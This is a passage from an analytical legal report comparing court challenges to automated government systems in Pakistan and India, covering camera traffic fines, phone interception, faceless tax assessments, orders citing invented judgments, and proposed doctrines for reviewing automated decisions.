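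Sheikh's second reason was that a traffic offence is personal, so the state cannot fine an owner who was not driving, and someone who buys the vehicle afterwards is never liable. He also ruled that the threat to impound the bus was illegal. He quashed Sher's tickets and told the province's chief secretary to bring the lack of a legal framework to the chief minister's attention.

Sher won without having to show that a camera had made a mistake, because the judge could compare the printed form with the section that required it. But the ruling had little practical effect, because on 23 June two judges of the same court suspended it while they heard the government's appeal. According to 24 News HD's *Beware drivers* (2022), the government complained that it had not been a party to the case. That is hard to accept, since its own lawyer had argued the case and PakCaseLaw's *LHC law reports* lists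 it as *Falak Sher v Government of the Punjab*. According to Dawn, the Authority argued more plausibly in its own appeal that Sher had not sued it, though its chief operating officer had attended a hearing.

One of the appeal judges, Asjad Javed Gharal, asked how the Authority could issue tickets without a change in the law, but the bench let the fines continue. The outcome of the appeal is unclear.

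### The 2025 amendment

The Punjab government eventually supplied the missing law, first through an ordinance and then through *The Provincial Motor Vehicles (Amendment) Bill 2025* (Provincial Assembly of the Punjab, 2025). The bill allows the Authority to record violations "automatically by use of artificial intelligence" and to generate tickets through the same system. It does not require an officer to look at the evidence first, so a driver would struggle to argue that the law demands application of mind before a ticket is issued.

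The vehicle's owner has 15 days from receiving the ticket to contest it in court. If he was not driving, he has to prove this to a senior traffic officer with "convincing evidence", and the driver then becomes liable. A company with a list of its drivers' shifts can manage this, but a man who sold his motorcycle for cash years ago may have no document and no idea who was riding it.

The bill adds 10 percent to a fine not paid by the deadline and lets the authorities impound the vehicle. If the owner still has not paid 15 working days later, the debt grows by another 10 percent every two weeks. If each increase applies to the full outstanding amount, a fine of 1,000 rupees reaches about 13,100 after a year of these increases. In just under two years it would equal the price of a 100,000-rupee motorcycle, and the authorities could then have the motorcycle auctioned through a court.

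The bill also takes effect retrospectively from 1 October 2018, which would cover the tickets that Sheikh found unlawful. Article 12 of Pakistan's constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was not an offence at the time, or imposing a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. Speeding was already an offence, so the legislature can probably validate a ticket against the person who was driving. Backdating the owner's liability is harder to defend, because Sheikh held that an owner who was not driving committed no offence.

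Sher filed a new petition in April 2025. i News Pakistan's *E-Challan law challenged in Lahore High Court* (2025) reports his argument that the system denies people a fair trial. The court's registrar objected that he had not attached a certified copy of the government's earlier appeal, and no ruling on the petition is known. Khattak's *Heavy Traffic Challans Challenged in Lahore High Court* (2026) describes a separate June 2026 petition about the size of the fines.

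In August 2026, Punjab began letting people contest tickets and submit evidence online, according to *E-challan* (Soomro, 2026). *Court proceedings begin against digital traffic challan defaulters in Lahore* (Dunya News, 2026) reported that in November the authorities began court proceedings against people in Lahore who had not paid, when nearly 800,000 tickets there were outstanding.

### The petitions against Karachi's system

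Karachi's system began issuing fines on 27 October 2025. Three days later Ahmed Nadeem Awan, a politician from the Pakistan Markazi Muslim League, asked the Sindh High Court to suspend it. Jamaat-i-Islami, the Karachi Bus Owners Association and others filed similar petitions. The court had still not decided them more than a year later:

| Hearing | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | The judges refused to suspend the fines before hearing both sides |
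| 11 December 2025 | They refused again and ordered a detailed report by 15 January |
| 18 February 2026 | The traffic police replied; other officials got more time |
| 6 April 2026 | The chief secretary, the mayor and others had still not replied |
| May 2026 | The government's lawyer got more time again |

Dawn's *Petition lands in SHC against e-ticketing system* (2025) describes Awan's petition, which relies on several constitutional rights. He argues that drivers cannot obey worn-away lane markings or broken traffic lights, so fines of 5,000 to 100,000 rupees are disproportionate. He says that enforcing the system only in Karachi breaches the equality guarantee in Article 25. He also complains under Article 10A that drivers have no effective way to contest a ticket.

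In February, the traffic police answered the first argument by telling the court that the cameras issued fines only on roads with working signs and markings, as Dawn's *E-challan only on roads with signage in Karachi, SHC told* (2026) reported. The petitioners name areas where they say the signals were broken. The judges could resolve much of this without any knowledge of the software, by asking for a list of camera locations and sending someone to inspect a sample.

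The complaint that drivers have no remedy seems overstated. *Deterrence, with potholes*, in The News, describes how a driver fined despite wearing a seat belt can contest the ticket in person. But the traffic courts that the police cited as a safeguard were still being set up in February, four months after the fines began. The police also halve fines paid within 14 days, which gives an innocent driver a reason to pay instead of contesting the ticket.

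The petitioners also say the fines are meant to raise money. Awan claimed that the state collected more than 10 million rupees in the first six hours, but The News' *Karachi's new e-challan system issues fines exceeding Rs12.5m in six hours* shows that such figures refer to fines issued rather than money collected. By 10 November the city had issued 50,000 tickets but recovered only about 2 million rupees, because most drivers used a waiver. Jamaat-i-Islami made a stronger argument by comparing Karachi with Lahore, where a speeding motorcyclist owed 200 rupees instead of 5,000. For someone earning 40,000 rupees a month, the Karachi fine is an eighth of a month's income. The judges were unimpressed and replied that "every place has its own dynamics", according to The Express Tribune's *Constitutional bench denies stay against e-challan system in Karachi* (2025).

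Tariq Mansoor, a lawyer and one of the petitioners, made a narrower argument that may be the most promising. The government issued the notification amending the schedule of fines on 1 October 2025 but did not publish it in the official gazette until 1 December. Mansoor argues that every fine imposed under it before publication was unlawful. If the notification took effect only on publication, drivers could at least challenge the new amounts for the first five weeks. The judges would need to check only the two dates and the law on publication. In December they criticised the government for not settling such matters beforehand, but postponed a decision until it had replied.

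Mansoor also found that the motor vehicle law now has two sections numbered 121-A, according to The News' *SHC directs govt to file comments on petitions against ‘discriminatory’ e-challan system* (2025). A 2023 amendment used that number for the power to change the schedules, and a 2025 amendment used it again for traffic courts. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake rather than a repeal of the earlier power.

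At the December hearing, the judges observed that a driver who waits at a red light at 4 am on the way to the airport risks being robbed or killed. A police officer at the junction could take that danger into account, but a camera that applies a fixed rule will record a violation. Having an officer review the picture before the ticket goes out could restore some of this discretion, but the bench did not order such a review. It also noticed a change in the city's traffic since the launch, and a government lawyer told it that accidents had halved. Six weeks is too short to establish that, particularly without published figures.

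Some petitioners say the authorities have blocked the identity cards of vehicle owners with traffic violations. If so, the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on debtors' cards could help them, because it requires clearer legal authority than a general enforcement power. Otherwise, someone whose car was cloned or sold could have their card blocked and lose access to their bank account because of another person's driving.

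Before the May hearing, the Sindh government had defended the system in court as a public safety measure (The News, *SHC directs govt to file comments on plea challenging e-challan*, 2026). The main concession to drivers came on 3 December 2026, when the provincial cabinet approved a revised schedule of fines with separate penalties for different kinds of vehicle (Geo News, *Sindh approves new traffic fine schedule for motorcycles, cars and other vehicles*, 2026). Drivers with outstanding tickets will also have six months to pay (Ahmed, *Sindh approves new traffic fine rules, offers six-month payment window for e-challans*, 2026). Neither change settles whether the tickets were lawful, and no judgment on the petitions was known by then.

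### The leaked phone calls

The Islamabad High Court's proceedings on phone interception tested whether a court can find out what a secret system does, which makes them relevant to automated decisions. Interception is not itself an automated decision, because the equipment only delivers the call to an agency and people decide what to do with it.

The cases began after recordings of private calls appeared on social media. One allegedly featured Najam Saqib, the son of a former chief justice, and a parliamentary committee began to investigate it. Another was of Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, and her lawyer. Both Saqib and Bibi petitioned the Islamabad High Court (IHC). *IHC seeks govt’s response on audio leaks* (Bashir, 2023) reported that in May 2023 Justice Babar Sattar asked the government who had recorded the calls and under what law.

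He made little progress in finding out who was responsible. The intelligence agency ISI told him that it lacked the capacity to trace the source of material on social media, according to Aaj English TV's *ISI ‘lacks’ capacity to find out source of information*. He then told a second agency, the Intelligence Bureau, to compare the times of posts to identify the accounts that had released the call.

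The question about the law was more productive. The prime minister's office, two ministries and the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, which regulates phone companies, denied that any agency had permission to record calls. Sattar reasoned that if nobody had authorised interception, anyone who carried it out or helped with it was, on the evidence so far, committing a crime. The Express Tribune (2024) lists four statutes he cited, including the Fair Trial Act, under which a High Court judge can issue a surveillance warrant.

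On 29 May 2024 he barred the intelligence agencies and police, until the next hearing, from surveilling anyone without such a warrant. He also barred phone companies from letting their equipment be used for surveillance and warned them that they could face prosecution. The companies were therefore at legal risk even if the agencies admitted nothing.

By the end of June the court had learned of the Lawful Intercept Management System. Digital Rights Monitor reports that the system can monitor any user's calls and text messages, and that phone companies ran it on the regulator's orders without a legal framework. According to Global Voices' *Pakistan's intelligence agencies gain legal cover for surveillance* (2024), the companies gave agencies access to the calls, messages and browsing data of 2 percent of their users, about 4 million people. The figure could be either the number of people the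 agencies monitored or the number the system could cover at one time. In the second case, the agencies could have monitored more than 4 million people over a year by changing targets.

Sattar had obtained this information without inspecting any equipment. His 29-page order gave the government six weeks to report on the system, according to Aaj English TV's *Audio leaks case* (2024). In it, he also said he expected the prime minister to seek reports from the intelligence agencies. He ordered the regulator's chairman and members to explain why he should not punish them for contempt. *PTA faces show-cause notice in leaks case* (Arif, 2024) quotes his view that they had misrepresented the facts in "an attempt to divert the course of justice".

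### The government's authorisation and the Supreme Court's order

On 8 July 2024 the government used section 54 of the Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-organization) Act 1996 to authorise the ISI to intercept calls and messages in the interest of national security. Lawyers challenged the authorisation within days, according to the Islamabad High Court's *Shafqat Mehmood Chauhan, etc. Vs Federation of Pakistan, etc* (2024). It is unclear how that case ended.

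The notification gave the ISI a legal basis for future interception but, unlike Punjab's traffic bill, was not written to apply retrospectively. It also left open whether the agency still needs a judge's warrant for each person. The government can argue that section 54 is a separate power, but the petitioners can credibly reply that the warrant procedure would mean little if one notification could replace it for every phone user. In *Benazir Bhutto v President of Pakistan* (1998), the Supreme Court had already condemned phone tapping as a violation of dignity and privacy.

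The government also appealed against Sattar's orders. Dawn's *SC bars IHC from proceeding with audio leaks case* (2024) reported that on 19 August Justices Aminuddin Khan and Naeem Akhtar Afghan of the Supreme Court barred the High Court from continuing with the case. They considered that the orders of 29 May and 25 June went beyond the High Court's powers.

That objection had some basis. The petitions concerned particular recordings, while the May order restricted surveillance across the country. Dawn reported that phone companies had stopped sharing data even for ordinary criminal investigations, scores of which stalled until Sattar allowed the companies to help police with suspects after a crime. But Sattar could hardly establish who had recorded the calls without asking what equipment could record them. The Supreme Court could have narrowed the nationwide ban and let him continue that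 inquiry.

Two months later, the 26th Amendment added a similar limit to the constitution, barring courts from going beyond the contents of an application. A petitioner who suspects secret surveillance therefore has to explicitly ask the court to have the system disclosed, even though she may not know its name. It is unclear whether the Supreme Court ever decided the government's appeal. The Supreme Court's order came 16 days before the regulator's chairman and members were due to explain themselves in the High Court.

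## The doctrines and remedies compared

The Islamabad phone case produced one of the boldest orders in these disputes, and Pakistan's Supreme Court stopped the proceedings less than three months later. The table compares it with the other main cases. Where the filing date is unknown, the time runs from the earliest point the petitioner could have sued, and the entry is marked "at most".

| Case and system | Doctrine | Strongest order | Time from filing | Software disclosed? | Did its use continue? |
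|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar for welfare, India | Proportionality | Struck down some uses, upheld welfare | About 6 years | Accuracy figures only | Yes |
| Unlinked ration cards, Koili Devi | None decided | Notice to every state | 3 years | No | Yes |
| Digital identity checks, Pragya Prasun | Right to life; disability statute | 20 directions | About 1 year | Not at issue | Yes, with alternatives |
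| Ration-card matching, Masood | None decided | Field checks of cancelled cards | About 2 years | No | Yes |
| Blocked identity cards, Hamdullah | Legality | Restored 11 cards | 20 months at most | No | Yes |
| Voter flags, Mostari Banu | None decided | Gave disputed claims to judges | 3 months | Names of flagged voters only | Yes |
| Dharani's data demands, Kasibhatla | Legality | Barred demands for Aadhaar and caste details | Weeks | User manual | Yes, until 2025 |
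| Bihar's land registration rule, Samiullah | Legality; arbitrariness | Quashed the rule | About 6 years at most | No software at issue | No |
| Police face matching, Hyderabad | None decided | Notice to the state and police | 8 months at most | Few details | Unclear |
| Police face matching, Delhi | None decided | Committee of inquiry | 3 weeks | Number of matches | No order to stop |
| Traffic fines, Lahore | Legality | Quashed the tickets | About 6 months at most | Not at issue | Yes |
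| Traffic fines, Karachi | None decided | Report from the government | 6 weeks | No | Yes |
| Phone interception, Islamabad | Legality | Barred surveillance without a warrant | About 1 year | Existence and capacity | Unclear |

### How judges dealt with the software

In five of the 13 cases, the judges relied on the legality requirement, and each time they restored, quashed or halted something. Six cases have produced no ruling on whether the system was lawful. Legality complaints are easier to decide because a judge needs little more than the statute. But wins on legality do not always last. An appeal bench suspended the Lahore ruling within weeks, and Punjab later wrote camera fines into its law.

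No court appears to have ordered an independent test of any of these programs or made the state reveal a matching threshold. Judges instead asked whether officials had given people notice and a hearing. A hearing helps the person who attends it, but the rule that flagged her stays in force. In West Bengal, for example, judicial officers had to clear voters called "Md" one at a time. The Election Commission could have cleared all of them in one run by changing its program to treat "Md" and "Mohammed" as the same name.

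The Indian Supreme Court eventually questioned the rule itself. *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* (Jain, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the judges asked how someone already on the 2003 voter list could fall into the discrepancy category. By then the election was over and nine months had passed since their first main order. In August the Trinamool Congress had told the judges that the winning margin in some constituencies was smaller than the number of deleted voters. *'Can We Direct Fresh Elections?'* (Jain, 2026) reports that they responded by asking whether they could order fresh elections at all. An interim order can therefore decide a dispute in practice, even when the judges say it decides nothing.

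Courts also preferred manual rechecking to suspending a system, but rechecking is slow when software has flagged millions of people. At ten minutes each, rechecking West Bengal's 13.6 million flags would take about 2.3 million hours, or a year's full-time work for more than 1,100 officials.

Judges have some reason to be wary of suspending an automated system. When the Telangana High Court barred the government from demanding personal details through Dharani, the government treated the order as a stay on all sales of non-agricultural property. Switching off the scanners in ration shops without a paper procedure to replace them could leave everyone without grain. A court can avoid this by suspending only the harmful consequence, for example by barring cancellations until officials have visited the family. The Supreme Court did not impose that condition in either of its ration-card cases.

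### India's faceless tax assessments

Indian taxpayers have had quicker and firmer results. Under faceless assessment, a taxpayer whose return the department questions never meets the officers who decide the case, an arrangement meant to prevent bribery. A national centre assigns the case to a unit of officers and passes on all messages electronically. The unit can ask other teams to verify facts or give technical advice. If it wants to raise the taxpayer's assessed income, it must send a notice listing the proposed changes and consider the reply. The centre may have another team review the proposal before the unit issues the order.

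In a faceless assessment, software selects the officers but the officers decide the tax, so the assessment is not in itself an automated decision. The law as parliament amended it in 2022, reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessment*, defines the allocation system as an algorithm for assigning cases at random. The definition allows machine learning, but does not prove that the department uses it. The earlier text, in the Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessment* (2021), also let the assessment centre check draft orders with an "automated examination tool" under a risk strategy. According to BloombergQuint, a petition in the Madras High Court complained that the department had not published that strategy.

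The main weakness in the 2021 law was its hearing procedure. A taxpayer could request a video hearing, but a senior official had to approve it. In *Sanjay Aggarwal v. National Faceless Assessment Centre Delhi* (Delhi High Court, 2021), the taxpayer had declared an income of about 3.3 million rupees, and the tax department proposed to raise it to about 13.4 million. He asked for a hearing three times in April 2021. The department sent a second draft on 23 April, gave him until midnight on 25 April to object, and issued its order on 28 April without hearing him.

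The department argued that the law said only that a taxpayer "may" request a hearing. The judges replied that officials still had to consider the request. They noted that the department's lawyers in several cases knew of no standards for deciding which requests to approve. The judges quashed the order on 2 June, 35 days after the department made it, and left open whether the department could start again.

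Other High Courts found similar faults. BloombergQuint counted thousands of writ petitions in the scheme's first year and described a Calcutta case in which officials never sent the password for a video hearing. In Bombay High Court's *Mantra Industries Limited v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2021), the final order copied the draft and added only one sentence, which said the company had not justified leaving out certain details. The company had supplied those details six weeks earlier. The judges found no application of mind and threatened to make officers pay costs out of their salaries if such orders continued. The Supreme Court later sent the case back and expunged the High Court's observation, according to the case digest *Mantra Industries Ltd v. NFAC*, so the ruling carries little weight as precedent.

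Taxpayers can skip the tax system's own appeals if the department has breached natural justice, as the Delhi High Court (2021) confirmed in another faceless case. The electronic procedure also makes such a breach easy to prove, because every notice and reply passes through the centre and leaves a dated record. A judge can therefore see that a reply arrived before the order that ignored it.

### The repeal of the voiding clause

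Section 144B(9) of the Income Tax Act originally made an assessment void if officials did not follow the faceless procedure. In 2022 parliament removed the clause retrospectively from 1 April 2021, the day it had come into force. TaxGuru's *Amendment in Faceless Assessment under section 144B of the Income Tax Act* reproduces the government's explanation that disputes over information technology problems had led to "unnecessary litigation". The same amendment removed the need for approval of hearings, so officers had to grant one to any taxpayer who asked after receiving a notice of proposed changes.

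A flour mill challenged the repeal of section 144B(9) in the Allahabad High Court, arguing that it removed a safeguard against arbitrary decisions. According to Taxmann's *Repeal of Sec. 144B(9) by FA 2022 with retrospective effect isn’t unconstitutional* (2022), the court upheld the repeal, reasoning that the clause had placed a burden on the department without giving taxpayers any right. But the digest *Sapna Flour Mills Ltd. v. UOI* records that the court set aside the order against the mill because officials had not heard the company.

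The repeal therefore removed an automatic penalty for every procedural slip, but the rules of natural justice still apply, and High Courts have continued to quash orders. TaxGuru's *Madras HC Sets Aside Faceless Assessments* (2026) describes a batch of cases in which the department had not issued the required notices and drafts.

Parliament has continued to amend the scheme. According to an Income Tax Appellate Tribunal order, the Telangana High Court had ruled that local officers could not begin a reassessment outside the faceless system. In 2026 parliament added a section on jurisdiction over reassessments and again backdated it to April 2021. A new income tax law replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026, according to the Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Income-tax Act, 2025 comes into force from 1st April, 2026* (2026). Section 273 of the new law requires officers to give the taxpayer "an opportunity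 of being heard", as quoted in the Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessment* (2026). The section leaves the detailed steps to rules, which the government can change more easily than a statute.

### Orders that cited non-existent judgments

In March 2025 the faceless centre assessed KMG Wires, a private company, at 27.91 crore (279.1 million) rupees of income instead of the 3.09 crore (30.9 million) it had declared. Most of the increase came from loans from its directors. The officer justified counting the opening balance of those loans by citing three judgments that do not exist. The officer also disallowed some purchases because a supplier had supposedly not answered a query, although the supplier had sent a reply of about 100 pages.

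The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment on 6 October 2025. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the order, in which the judges warned that officials must verify AI results and not rely on them "blindly". ThePrint reported that the officer had used AI-generated case law, which is likely, but the court did not establish it. The department admitted only to an error, and the judges said the department had to show where the case law came from.

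The judges told the officer to issue a new notice, hold a hearing, give at least seven days' notice of any judgments relied on, and finish by 31 December. These conditions would improve most welfare decisions too. For example, a family that received the vehicle record a week before a hearing could check the owner's name in time to object.

India's Supreme Court soon made the rule much stricter. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), it set aside an insolvency ruling because a tribunal had relied on invented precedents and quotations. The court said such a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented material did not affect the result. Two months later, in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), it applied this rule to a customs commissioner who had cited nonexistent cases when imposing a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees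 on a diamond trader. The judges checked the citations themselves, cancelled the penalty and sent the matter to a different officer.

A false match can corrupt a decision as badly as a false citation, but no court has held that every ration cancellation based on a false match is "no decision". Judges have a practical reason for the difference, since they can look up a judgment in minutes but cannot use law reports to check whether a family owns a car. They also have a direct interest in the integrity of precedent. For the person affected, however, an invented case and a wrongly attributed car are the same kind of fault, because in both the official relied on something untrue without checking it.

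### Why taxpayers did better

Money helps litigants, but it explains who can afford to sue better than who wins. KMG Wires was contesting nearly 250 million rupees of additional income, so a lawyer's fee was a sensible expense. Bismillah Bee's ration card was worth at most 468 rupees a month. Abbu Hashim, a retired driver, got his identity card back, while political parties with experienced lawyers are still waiting for rulings in Karachi and West Bengal. Large companies wait as well. *Section 144B* (Singh, 2026) describes a case brought by JSW Minerals, a trading company that had bought more than 10 billion rupees of goods in a year. It filed its petition in 2023, and the Bombay High Court decided it in January 2026.

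A clear statute is a better explanation. The tax law specifies what notice an officer must send and when a hearing is due, so a judge can check the file against those requirements. The NADRA Ordinance and the disability law helped petitioners in the same way. Courts kept enforcing the duty after the 2022 repeal removed the penalty for breach, which suggests that the clear duty matters more than the penalty clause. However, Koili Devi's family did not get a quick remedy, even though the Aadhaar Act clearly requires that people without a number be offered another form of identification.

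The explanation that best fits the results is that courts hesitate to reopen large numbers of past decisions. When a court quashes one tax assessment, the department only has to issue a new notice and hold a hearing. Taxpayers filed thousands of petitions, but each judge decided them singly or in small batches. Statewide orders also succeeded when they only stopped officials from imposing a requirement in future, as with Bihar's registration rule and Dharani's demand for caste details. The courts were much more hesitant when a ruling could have unsettled 1.9 million cancelled cards or 2.7 million removals from the electoral roll. In Lahore, the appeal bench suspended a ruling that cast doubt on more than 4 million tickets.

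This explanation is incomplete, since a ban on scanning future protests would reopen nothing, yet the Supreme Court has not granted one. Lawyers and trade publications also chose which tax cases to report, and nobody appears to have published the share of faceless petitions that fail, so taxpayers may lose more often than the reported cases suggest.

### Stricter review and the burden of proof

In *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine*, Sharma, an advocate at the Punjab and Haryana High Court, argues that Indian courts should develop a doctrine for automated decisions without waiting for parliament. Sharma says Wednesbury review assumes a chain of human reasoning that a judge can follow, so a judge cannot tell whether a result is irrational when a statistical model has weighed thousands of data points. Sharma would use proportionality instead and treat an opaque model as presumptively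 disproportionate if the state could have used an understandable one.

One objection is that judges would end up choosing software, which they have neither the training nor the mandate to do. Another is that an understandable program can be less accurate. Suppose an opaque model wrongly flags 5,000 of a million eligible families, while a simple rule that is easier to challenge wrongly flags 20,000. West Bengal's discrepancy rules were simple enough to fit in a short list, and they flagged millions of voters. A court should therefore ask for the error rates of both options before preferring the understandable one.

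Changing the test might also achieve little by itself. Wednesbury did not determine the outcome of any of the 13 cases. The Aadhaar majority applied proportionality and still upheld the welfare scheme, because it accepted the government's facts. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a police force's use of facial recognition was disproportionate. It ruled the use unlawful because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because the force had not done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias.

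Sharma's proposal to shift the burden of proof would probably make more difference. If a petitioner showed a pattern of exclusion or an unexplained refusal, the court would presume that the decision was arbitrary, and the state would have to produce its logs and audits to rebut that presumption. Lord Sales has suggested something similar for systems that an authority cannot explain.

The state could object that courts would set aside sound decisions because of poor record-keeping, and that people who are not entitled to a benefit would exploit the presumption. Both risks are real, but a court can limit them through its choice of remedy, for example by restoring a ration card until the state produces its evidence. If the state then proves that the family owns a car, it will have lost a few months of grain. Wrongly leaving the card cancelled would leave an eligible family without food for the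 same period.

### Notices that explain the decision

Sharma's proposal would give anyone who loses a right through an automated decision a plain summary of the logic. Sharma's example of an adequate reason is "Income mismatch detected via integrated tax databases". That is better than "rejected", but a family could not answer it without knowing which record the program used, which database it came from, how much income it showed and where to correct it. In Bee's case, the useful information was a registration number.

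Governments usually object that disclosure would help fraudsters and expose trade secrets. Neither concern justifies withholding the record in a welfare case. The rule against car owners is already public, and a registration number reveals nothing about Posidex's code. The fraud objection has more force when a petitioner wants the exact threshold, since someone could alter the spelling of a name to stay just below it. Secrecy is easiest to justify for police watchlists, because telling a suspect about a match could help him escape. In those cases a judge could examine the evidence privately and order disclosure later.

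A machine-learning model may combine so many measurements that any short explanation is only an approximation. Data matching largely avoids this problem because officials can show the person the two linked records without explaining how the program scored them.

### Testing before use

Sharma would also require the state to assess a system's effects before introducing it and to give the assessment to a court on request. The assessment would have to show that the training data were not biased. The European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, including those that determine access to public benefits.

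Assessments can become a formality, particularly if the department that wants the software writes them. Sharma's focus on training data would also miss many South Asian systems, because those that apply fixed rules, such as BISP's travel filter, have no training data. Courts are also badly placed to design a testing regime, although Sharma thinks they can build the whole doctrine from existing principles. They can ask whether a test took place, but a legislature or regulator would have to say who conducts it and what it covers.

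A small trial would address much of this. Before cancelling anything, a state could send officials to visit 1,000 flagged families chosen at random. If 300 were eligible, the true share of wrong flags would very probably lie between 27 and 33 percent. The visits would take a few weeks and cost little compared with rechecking millions of cases afterwards. Officials could also visit a random sample of families the program had not flagged, to estimate how many ineligible people it missed. A court could ask for both figures without technical expertise.

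### A right to a human decision

Sharma's last requirement is an identified officer who can overrule the software and must defend the decision in court. This restates the application-of-mind doctrine for automated systems. The Supreme Court has already ordered a version of this requirement for disabled people rejected by a digital identity check.

One weakness is that officers may sign whatever the software produces, as happened with West Bengal's notices. Personal responsibility could also lead officers to send more eligible people to hearings, because they may be blamed for letting an ineligible person through but not for holding an unnecessary hearing. Human decisions are also slower and bring back opportunities for bribery that faceless assessment and Samagra Vedika were meant to remove.

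These objections show that a signature is not enough, but human review may still be useful. The law could set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, require specific reasons, and make departments publish how often officers overrule the program. If officers overruled none of 100,000 flags from a program known to make mistakes, a judge could infer that nobody was reviewing them. Governments could also save money by reserving human decisions for cases where someone stands to lose something. A program that only approves applications does little harm to the applicants, though it may waste public money.

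### The gap in India's data protection law

Sharma points out that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 contains no rule on automated decisions. Section 7(b) allows the state to process personal data without fresh consent to provide subsidies, benefits, services, certificates, licences and permits, subject to conditions. The section covers most of the welfare systems in dispute. The table compares the Act with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 deals with automated decisions.

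| Question | India's 2023 Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Can software alone make a decision with serious effects? | No specific limit | Only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
| Can the person learn how the decision was made? | No express right | Yes, through "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Can the person have a human review it? | No express right | Yes, in contract and consent cases; otherwise the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards |

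The Indian Act requires organisations to keep data accurate if they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. Sharma treats the right to correction in Section 12 as the main safeguard, but notes that people cannot use it well if they don't know which entry caused the refusal. The section also refers only to data that a person has consented to let the state or a company use, so a family whose vehicle records the state combined without asking may have difficulty relying on it. The government's November 2025 timetable also delayed most of the Act's provisions until May 2027.

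Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an authority might avoid it by having an official sign them. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to refuse a loan. On that reasoning, Bee could have argued that Samagra Vedika's result was itself the automated decision when officials simply followed it. Telangana could have replied that a state law authorised the system, but it would have had to identify the law and its safeguards. Police matching in the EU falls under a separate directive, so Article 22 would have been less useful to the protesters in Delhi.

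Indian lawmakers have accepted a duty of disclosure in at least one setting. Sharma describes a 2025 Karnataka bill that requires companies such as delivery platforms to tell gig workers the main factors that determine their work and pay. A delivery rider could then learn why an app had offered them less work, but would have no equivalent right to learn why the state had cancelled their ration card.

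### Pakistan's Supreme Court on AI in Ishfaq Ahmed

Pakistan's best-known judicial statement about AI came in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, a dispute between two brothers over a rented property near Lahore. The litigation began in 2018, and in 2025 Justices Syed Mansoor Ali Shah and Aqeel Ahmed Abbasi ruled for Ishfaq Ahmed, who claimed to own the property. According to Jamali, Shah then addressed the seven-year delay and recommended that courts use AI to work faster. Pakistan had about 2.22 million pending cases in 2024.

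The judgment allows AI to assist judges but not to replace their reasoning. Jamali, a civil judge in Sindh, explains that the judgment suggests using software to assign cases, which would give senior judges less discretion over who hears them. India's tax department assigns assessments by algorithm for a similar reason. The Court also recognised problems with errors, privacy and transparency, and called on two national judicial bodies to write guidelines.

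These remarks concern judges, not the officials who block identity cards or remove women from a cash programme. The Court also made them after it had settled the brothers' dispute, so they were not necessary to the result. The Federal Constitutional Court can treat them as persuasive at most. A petitioner could still use the reasoning by analogy. Article 10A guarantees due process in determining civil rights, and if a judge may not leave that task to software, an official who decides whether someone is a citizen arguably may not either. India's Supreme Court took a comparable step in 2026, when it extended its rule for courts and tribunals to a customs officer.
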